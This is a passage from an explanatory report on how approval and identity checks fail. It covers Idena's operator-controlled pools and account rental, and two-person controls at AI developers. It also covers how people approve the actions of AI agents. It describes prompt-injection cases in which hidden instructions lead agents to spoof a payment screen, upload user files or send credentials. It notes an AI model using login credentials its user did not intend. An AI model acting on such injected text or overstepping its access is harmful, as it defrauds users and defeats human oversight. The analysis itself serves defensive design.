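After 18 months, Idena had about 6,000 accounts, and groups of them were sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. The money then went to currency exchanges rather than back to the accounts. Altered versions of Idena's software also appeared that let people take the test without seeing their private keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people who would take the tests, or recruit others to take them, for payment in local currency.

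The evidence improved in March 2021, when Idena began letting accounts join openly declared pools. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, using the public record of transactions, community chat channels and operators' private messages to Idena's team. They looked for signs that the operator held the members' private keys:

- Accounts joined or left the pool simultaneously or one after another.
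- Members' earnings from before they joined went to the operator, who had not yet done anything for them.
- The operator kept later earnings or sent them to an exchange.
- When an account closed, its locked money went to the operator too.

With minor exceptions, all 31 pools showed all of these signs. Some pools also sent money to each other, and counting each linked group as one business leaves 23 operators. Together they controlled about 48% of the network's rewards. The three largest had 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

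These figures may be too low, because the researchers did not analyse another 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts, which held 21.5% of the network. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman hold its currency, but the findings are unfavourable to the network.

The Russian operator had roughly a tenth of all accounts, or more than 1,000. Suppose a software project had required five approvals, accepted them from anyone Idena had certified as human, and let the author of a change choose the approvers. The operator could have supplied all five approvals for 200 changes without reusing an account. In the terms used for the wallet thefts, the effective number of approvers would have been one, because the operator held the keys to all five accounts and the five real people they belonged to only solved picture puzzles. If the project had instead drawn two accounts at random, the chance of both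 belonging to this operator would have been about 1%.

### Employees, dupes or customers?

The study did not measure what participants received. An account typically earned between $2 and $14 per test, and its operator decided how much to pass on. The operators in Russia and Indonesia confirmed that they paid people. If they paid the median local wage for half an hour's work, each test would have cost them about $1.09 per account in Russia and $0.36 in Indonesia, on the study's wage estimates, which would have left a good profit. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether the children received money or thought it was a game.

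The study calls most participants "puppets", meaning people who never had their private keys or didn't understand what the keys were for. Operators replied that they were providing a service. To earn the full reward, a participant had to keep a computer running around the clock, update its software and convert the earnings into local money. An operator could do all this more cheaply. One operator said some people had come back after learning how Idena worked.

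Ohlhaver and colleagues accept that informed people who willingly handed over their keys could have produced the same pattern of transactions. They infer that most participants were uninformed, partly because nobody advertised key-holding services or complained publicly about being cheated, which would be surprising if so many people had knowingly trusted an operator with their money. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since people content with a small payment have little to complain about.

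Which explanation is right makes no difference to an approval rule. A treasurer who has the finance director's password can approve his own payments, whether she lent it to him or he tricked her into revealing it.

### What Idena tried

Idena first tried to inform participants who were using an operator's software. In December 2020 it began printing its web address on the puzzles so that they could find out what they were taking part in. Few of them left their operators. In one apparent case, a participant obtained the private key and took the locked money and some of the pool's earnings, and the operator complained of theft. Idena stopped printing the address in August 2022.

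Idena introduced declared pools in March 2021 as a compromise. Until then, each account needed its own continuously running computer, or node. A declared pool could use one node for all its members, but it got only one vote. Its operator no longer needed members' private keys, although the large operators evidently kept them.

This made pools more profitable. Suppose an account earns r per test, the participant's time costs t, and running a node costs n. The profit from a pool of a accounts was

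a(r − t − n) before the change, and a(r − t) − n after it.

If, for illustration, r = $5, t = $1 and n = $2, a pool of 100 accounts would have made $200 per test before the change and $398 after it. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%.

| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
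| Small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2% |

The limit of one vote per pool worked much better. Independent users still had a large majority of the votes, and they voted to tie rewards partly to the amount of money an account had locked up. This made rewards less equal, but two of the three largest operators closed their pools after this and later rule changes.

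This success would be hard to copy in an approval system. Idena's operators declared their pools because it saved them money, but someone who secretly controls three approvers benefits only if nobody finds out. Even Idena's 89% may include some hidden pools. Before 2021, operators gave each account its own server and internet address, which made the accounts look independent.

### World accounts for sale

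People have also offered World accounts for sale. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a May 2023 CoinDesk report that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified accounts for World's app from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Another article alleged that a World ID once cost $30. These reports are more than three years old and don't establish how many accounts changed hands. But at $30 each, five false reviewers would cost only $150.

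World could make these sales less attractive by letting a seller return to an Orb, cancel the credential she sold and get a new one. The buyer would then risk losing the account at any time, as buyers at Idena do. According to the study, World was planning this in December 2023 but had not yet introduced it. World could also compare the user's face with her Orb photograph at every use, as the Zoom badge does, which would make a stolen or bought account much less useful.

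Neither measure stops people from renting out their accounts, because the real owner can show her face whenever a customer pays her to. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that Idena's operators began hiring people only after the network made it hard to buy accounts. A market in purchased accounts may therefore be a sign that a network still lacks the stronger protections.

### Rental with guarantees

An account's owner and a stranger who wants to rent it have good reason not to trust each other. The owner may worry that the renter will lock her out or commit a crime in her name, and the renter may worry that she will take his money and then change the password.

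Technology can remove much of this problem. In *TEEvil*, Puddu, Lain and colleagues (2019) studied what they call identity lease, in which people rent out their online accounts under enforceable conditions. Their design relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't see into. A program inside it holds the password, allows only the actions the account's owner has agreed to, and pays her once they are done. They built a working example with a Reddit account to warn about the danger and discuss defences. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) showed that people can similarly rent, share or pool the use of a cryptocurrency wallet's private key under enforced rules.

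This kind of rental suits an attacker who needs only one approval. The lender could rent out a single use of her account and otherwise keep control of it, so she might accept a fairly low price. On the service's side, the approval would look like an ordinary action by the account's owner.

### Proving that a key has no restrictions

Ohlhaver and colleagues describe a defence called complete knowledge, which Kelkar and colleagues proposed in 2023. The holder of a private key proves that she can use it for anything she wants. Suppose Alice has sold her vote by locking her key in a sealed program that will sign only a ballot for Bob. She can't give the proof, because she can't sign a ballot for anyone else. If a voter can give the proof, a buyer can't enforce her promise to vote for Bob and has less reason to pay for it.

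Despite its name, a proof of complete knowledge doesn't show that only Alice knows the key. If she emails a copy to a friend, both can use it without restriction. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that such a proof may show that somebody has full access to a key, but not that it is the right person. Many of Idena's operators could have given one, because they held the participants' keys outright. Proofs of complete knowledge also don't prevent unenforceable deals, such as those between friends, or between an operator and someone who wants to be hired again next week.

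It also fits badly with the best hardware login keys, which even their owners cannot copy. Someone with unrestricted access to her own key can copy it in seconds. A company that knows its approvers is probably better off with hardware keys, because even a borrowed device can be in only one place at a time.

Voting researchers have another defence, called receipt-freeness, which prevents a voter from proving to a buyer how she voted. It is of little use when a payment has only two approvers and needs both, because a buyer who sees the money go out knows that both approved it.

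### Can a puzzle still tell people from AI?

Idena's puzzles seem to have kept software out until at least May 2022, but that is weak evidence that they still do, because AI models have since become far better at interpreting pictures. By August 2022, Idena was adding noise to the images to hinder AI.

*Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes relying on speed instead. To keep an account active, someone has to solve a new puzzle for it within seconds in every time window. Each answer is valid only for one account and one window, so nobody can save or reuse it. An attacker with m people who can each solve h puzzles per window can keep at most m × h accounts active. For example, ten people who can each solve three puzzles per window could maintain at most 30 accounts.

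They tried four kinds of puzzle on 30 people and on several publicly available AI models, with limits of between 5 and 30 seconds:

| Task | People's success | AI success | People's average time | AI's average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a distorted picture | 92% | 12% | 6.2 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| Solve a short reasoning problem | 85% | 18% | 11.8 seconds | 22.1 seconds |
| Respond aloud or with a movement | 100% | About 0% | 8.1 seconds | Not given |
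| Follow or select moving targets | 95% | About 0% | 14.5 seconds | Not given |

These results don't show that such puzzles would work now. They date from January 2026 at the latest, and developers have released much stronger models since. The researchers also used the models through their standard interfaces, without adapting them to the tasks. On several kinds of puzzle, slowness alone caused a significant share of the failures, which an attacker could avoid by using a faster model, even one that reasoned no better.

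The two scores of about zero are especially doubtful. One spoken task is to read a short random phrase aloud, which speech software has been able to do for decades. The models in the test were built for text and images, so they may have failed because they had no way to speak or to move a cursor in time. An attacker would use separate software for this. Maleki and colleagues accept that synthetic speech could defeat some of their tasks, and suggest changing the type of puzzle as AI improves. That would work only while people still do some quick tasks much better than AI.

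A low success rate for AI is not enough either. The proof of the m × h limit on accounts assumes that software solves a negligible share of the puzzles. But if an attacker runs 10,000 accounts and his software solves 12% of the puzzles, about 1,200 of the accounts will be active in any window even if he hires no one, and he needs only two to satisfy a two-approver rule.

Requiring several successes in a row, as Idena did, is a much better defence. If AI succeeded 12% of the time, only about two in 10,000 of the attacker's accounts would pass four windows running. But only 72% of honest people would pass all four if they succeeded 92% of the time. If AI's success rate rose to 80%, 41% of the attacker's accounts would get through. People with poor sight or limited movement would need alternative tasks, and the attacker could choose whichever alternative his software did best.

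Even a puzzle that no AI could solve would not prevent what happened at Idena. Maleki and colleagues allow for attackers who hire people, and claim only that the cost rises in proportion to the number of accounts. Idena's operators also had to pay for every extra participant, but they kept hiring because each account earned more than it cost. An attacker who wants two approvals needs to hire two people for less than a minute.

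### Catching lenders and removing the need to lend

A project can search its own records for the patterns that exposed Idena's pools. Accounts that joined on the same day, always approve within seconds of each other and never disagree may belong to one operator, and the project could count them as one approver until it has investigated. This will catch careless operators, but Ohlhaver and colleagues expect others to disguise their transactions once there is a penalty for being caught, and an operator can easily add a random delay. Some honest approvers will also look suspicious, such as two colleagues who approve a change right after discussing it.

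The project could then call the holders of the suspicious accounts separately and ask each to explain the change. A person who only lends out an account would probably struggle. The operator could feed them answers during the call, but that is much more work than signing with their keys.

It also helps if approvers have something to lose. An Idena participant who had never seen the private key risked losing only a small regular payment, while a well-known maintainer who lent out an account would risk a reputation built over years. A dozen such maintainers are probably safer approvers than thousands of strangers who qualify only by being human.

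Much of the lending in a company is probably for convenience, and the company can reduce it by giving people an easier alternative. If the finance director is often away, she needs a deputy with his own key. Adding a third possible approver weakens the rule slightly. If each approver independently has a 0.1 chance of accepting a fraudulent payment, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that at least two of three accept it is 0.028, compared with 0.01 for two fixed approvers. But if she lends her key to the treasurer, one person makes both decisions, and the chance is 0.1.

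## Human approval at AI developers and for AI agents

AI companies use approval rules to protect their models from theft and tampering. Many of their customers now spend part of the day approving the actions of AI agents, often on the same computer the agent is using.

### The change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives its model before every conversation. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics, such as a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

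xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It disclosed neither who made the change nor how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The review may have been a custom that an employee could ignore, or a technical lock that somebody with enough access could switch off. Either way, the person apparently had no need to deceive, invent or bribe a second approver, because the change went live without one. An approval rule protects a system only if the software that puts changes live refuses those without enough approvals.

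Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised afterwards to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Only the added checks address the cause. Publication lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but they can't tell whether the published prompt is the one Grok is running. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, so it had about three months' warning.

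Companies sometimes let engineers bypass review because a chatbot may start misbehaving when only one engineer is available. A narrower exception would let one person restore a prompt that two people had already approved, but not write a new one. That rule would have prevented anyone from making the change to Grok alone, while still letting a single engineer undo it.

### Two people for the model weights

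A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that several people had to approve access to the storage holding its weights, and that the access expired.

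Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar rule. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic also requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on every change. In February 2026, Anthropic said the two-person rule covered weights and "other sensitive resources".

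The expiry does more good in combination with another control, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, the limit is 20 gigabytes an hour, and a permission lasts four hours. A thief who tricked both people could take 80 gigabytes, or 4% of the model, and would need another 24 approvals to get the rest. (These figures are invented, and Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025.)

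Anthropic says the two-person rule makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. But its security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers, and defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore applies to everyone who can make a request under the two-person rule. Until 14 May 2025, it explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). A dishonest employee would still have to recruit or fool a colleague, so the rule probably helps against insiders too, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it is enough.

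Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, developers should have controls that restrict everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Including the chief executive is sensible, because a junior engineer is unlikely to refuse a request from the head of the company. The technical staff may be harder to restrict, because someone who administers the approval software might be able to add a second account to the list of approvers and use it to approve their own request.

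### What outsiders can check

Anthropic discloses a fair amount about how it identifies people. Besides requiring security keys, it lets only company-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights, makes users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations attempted from outside approved network locations. These controls would make it hard for someone with a stolen password to pass as an approver.

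Much less is public about independence. The 2025 report does not explain who chooses the second person, whether that person may work for the requester, or what they see before deciding. For public safety reasons, the February 2026 report omits part of its description of the rule. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of approvers would help anybody who wanted to bribe one. But Anthropic could publish the share of requests that approvers refuse, and how long they usually take to decide, without helping an attacker much. The second approval would be worth very little if approvers refused nothing and decided in ten seconds.

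Outside reviewers can see more if a company shares non-public evidence with them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received such evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. A reviewer with similar access could pick 20 past approvals at random and separately ask the two employees who gave each one what they had approved and why. People without such access can end up arguing about definitions. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants couldn't agree on whether Anthropic's policy covered the kind of theft they were discussing.

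A rule about copying weights also doesn't control who uses the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route the same day, after it had been open for several weeks.

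### What a click on "approve" proves

An AI agent that edits software or makes purchases usually asks its user before doing something risky. The user clicks "approve", and the system records that a human agreed. That record may rest on any of four claims, which differ a lot in strength:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A session was open | The account was logged in | The agent clicked the button itself |
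| Somebody touched a device | A security key registered a touch | It was a colleague, or the owner thought she was logging in |
| The device verified the enrolled person | It accepted her PIN, face or fingerprint | She had lent out her PIN, or was approving something else |
| That person approved this exact action | Her signature covers the action itself | She didn't read it or didn't understand it |

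An open session is very weak evidence that a person is acting, now that agents work inside their users' browsers. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warns that a service may see an ordinary logged-in customer when software is clicking. An agent may also use access it was never meant to use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had, very rarely, used login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

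Requiring a physical touch stops a software agent from approving an action by itself, but it doesn't show that the right person responded. Nametag makes this point in *AI can act. You should authorize* to sell identity checks, but the point is sound. A face check doesn't show that a finance director meant to approve the action, because she may have unlocked her phone for some other reason. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that a system has to establish presence and also link a deliberate approval to a specific action. A proof that a person has delegated to an agent, like those World's tool produces, does neither.

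### Signing one exact action

The strongest of the four claims requires a signature that is valid for only one action. Suppose an agent that works for the treasurer wants to pay a supplier $2 million, and the finance director has to approve it. A well-designed system would work roughly like this:

1. The agent sends the payment to an approval service on a machine that the agent can't control. The service writes it in a fixed format, with the amount, the account number and a deadline.
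2. The finance director's phone, which the agent can't control either, shows her the amount and the account.
3. The phone computes a digest, a code of fixed length calculated from the payment's exact text. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different digest.
4. The digest goes into the challenge that her security key will sign, next to the random number that an ordinary login uses alone.
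5. She enters her PIN or presents a fingerprint, and the key signs. The signed message also records whether the key verified its user or merely registered a touch.
6. Before paying, the bank's system computes the digest of the payment it is about to make and checks it against her signature.
7. The service stores the payment and the signature in a log that the agent can't edit, so that an auditor can repeat the check later.

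If a second officer must also approve, he reads the payment on his own phone and signs the same digest with his own key. The log then proves that both officers approved the same payment, which a click from each of them on a web page would not prove.

The digest has to be long because the agent writes the request and could prepare a harmful payment to match a harmless one. It could vary both in ways nobody would notice, such as the wording of the reference, until a version of each had the same digest. It would then show the finance director the harmless version and use her signature for the harmful one. With a 64-bit digest, the agent would have a better-than-even chance of finding a match after trying about four billion versions of each payment, which a modern computer can easily do. With the usual 256 bits, finding a match is far beyond any computer.

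Checking the signature just before the action matters as much as collecting it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws, reported by outsiders between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let code run before the user had answered. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in the project's settings file, which Claude Code ran while starting up. Even a strong signature would not have helped, because Claude Code had already run the command.

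### When the agent runs the same computer

Suppose the finance director approves on her laptop instead of her phone, and an agent has full control of that laptop. The agent has read a supplier's email containing hidden instructions from a thief. It requests a payment to the thief's account but alters the page to show her the real supplier's account. She checks the page carefully, touches her security key and enters her PIN.

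Because the display in step 2 has failed, every later step protects the wrong payment. The digest matches what the bank is about to pay, the signature is genuine, and the log shows that she approved the thief's account in person. Bybit's signers were in the same position when they relied on an altered website. Most security keys have no screen, so the owner can't use the key to check that what she is signing matches what she sees.

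The agent may also be able to read her PIN as she types it. It can't touch the key, but it can delay its request until a time when she expects to touch the key herself. If she logs in to the company's systems every morning at nine, a request that arrives at nine looks like part of her routine.

A phone solves this only if it is separate from the laptop. If she mirrors her phone's screen on her laptop, or approves payments in a chat program that is open on both, the agent may still be able to approve a payment itself. As with multi-signature wallets, the text on the phone must also come from the payment itself, not from the agent's summary. This is fairly easy for a payment, which has an amount and a recipient, but much harder for 4,000 lines of code. A cryptographic digest would bind her signature to the whole change, even though she almost certainly hadn't read all of it.

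### Designs and products from 2026

HARP (the Human Authorization & Review Protocol) is a proposal similar to the sequence above. According to its *Spec Overview*, people now approve a coding agent's work inside programs that the agent controls, and nothing ties what they reviewed to what the agent then runs. HARP would move the approval to a separate device. Each sensitive action would get a fixed format and a digest, and the person would sign either an approval or a refusal of that exact action. Signed refusals are a useful addition because an agent can't hide one and ask again as though nobody had answered.

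iProov, which sells face verification, published a competing idea in September. McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes it as a way to bind a provider's assertion that a human was present and approved to a machine-readable action. It is experimental, and its reference software is incomplete, as Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) reports. A company that relies on such an assertion has to trust the provider that makes it. If both approvers use the same provider, somebody who compromises it might be able to vouch for two people who were never there.

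Mastercard and Google designed Verifiable Intent for shopping. It puts the customer's verified identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase into one tamper-resistant record, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The customer approves her instructions with a biometric check before the agent can buy anything, and the agent then chooses the purchase. That is probably fine for a pair of shoes, but someone approving a $2 million payment should see the account number. The FIDO Alliance has started work on wider standards for agents. One of its board members calls binding human intent to an agent's action the hard problem.

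Burt (2026) reports in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents and that Proof is developing signed authorisation. According to Biometric Update's *ZeroBiometrics details how biometric AI agent authorization suite works*, ZeroBiometrics claims that its software binds human intent to an agent's actions using existing standards for certificates and access tokens. A buyer could test such claims by giving a hostile agent control of the approver's laptop and checking whether it can get a valid signature for a payment the approver never saw.

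In Biometric Update's *iProov warns of accountability vacuum with rise of autonomous AI agents*, iProov sets out three conditions for effective oversight: the right person with authority to decide, enough context to make a real choice, and a timestamped record tied to that person's verified identity. Cryptography and biometrics can help a lot with verifying identity and securing the record, but they do very little to ensure that the approver makes a real choice, particularly if she has already approved 50 requests that day.

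### Approval fatigue

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests they saw. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The share of harmful requests that users caught would be a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't report it. Anthropic does say that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that the problem appeared within weeks of launch.

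Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, which lets the agent read files but change only those in its working folder, and blocks network access by default. Within those limits the agent can work largely without asking for approval. Anthropic reported that this cut approval requests by 84% in its internal use. Suppose a developer used to get 1,000 requests a month and spent ten seconds on each. The developer would now get 160 and could spend about a minute on each in the same total time, but might not do so.

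Too many approval requests can also lead people to stop supervising altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users can turn them all off with one setting, which is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise in which software approves actions it judges safe. It catches about 83% of the agent's overeager actions before they happen.

Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a better use of their attention than checking each step. But they have to notice a problem in time, and interrupting the agent can't reverse a payment it has already made.

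### Many small approvals or a few large ones?

Many small approvals give the user more chances to catch an attack. Suppose a hijacked agent needs five harmful steps to steal files, and the user has a 20% chance of spotting each one. If these chances are independent, the user catches at least one step 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

But a tired user's mistakes come together. Suppose that half the time he clicks through everything and catches nothing, and the other half he spots 40% of harmful steps. His average is still 20% per step, but his chance of catching the attack falls to 46%. A single request that showed him the whole plan would do better if he spotted a harmful plan 60% of the time, which seems possible if he got only a few such requests a week. He would also see it before anything had happened, whereas a user who becomes suspicious at the fourth step has already approved three. (All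 these numbers are illustrative.)

A large approval has a different weakness because it may permit actions the approver never thought of. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had permission to contact Anthropic's servers, which it needs to function. Outsiders reported that a malicious file could exploit this permission. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its approved list. Anthropic now treats permission to contact an address as permission for everything an agent can do there.

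A person who starts an agent's task can also be approving many actions at once. In a February 2026 security test, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded him to run it. The prompt included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside server, placed among ordinary setup steps. The employee approved the task without noticing this instruction, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic concluded that only hard limits, such as blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, would reliably have prevented the transfer.

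Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion piece by a security director in the aerospace industry, argues that people can't keep up with fast agents and should audit the rules instead of individual actions. This is persuasive for thousands of small actions that a company can reverse, but much less so for the few it can't, such as releasing a large payment or copying a model's weights, where a day's delay usually does less harm than a mistake. Loosemore advises services to cap what an agent can spend, ask the person again before anything that really matters, send a receipt, and provide a way to undo the action, which fits this division fairly well.

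Two officers could approve a list of regular suppliers and a weekly limit for the treasurer's agent, which could then pay those suppliers without further approval. A payment to a new account, or one above the limit, would need two new signatures made on separate phones. The company should set the limit at an amount it could afford to lose, because a hijacked agent may spend all of it.

### Whose agent is it?

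An agent also makes it easier to miscount the people involved. If a treasurer's agent prepares a payment and the treasurer approves it, two parties appear in the log, but one person has started and completed the task. The same happens when an engineer tells an agent to change a program and then approves the change. An approval system should record each agent under the name of the person it works for, and should not count that person as an independent approver of the agent's requests.

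Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This is reasonable as an extra check, but Claude would be a poor substitute for a second human approver, particularly when it also wrote the change.
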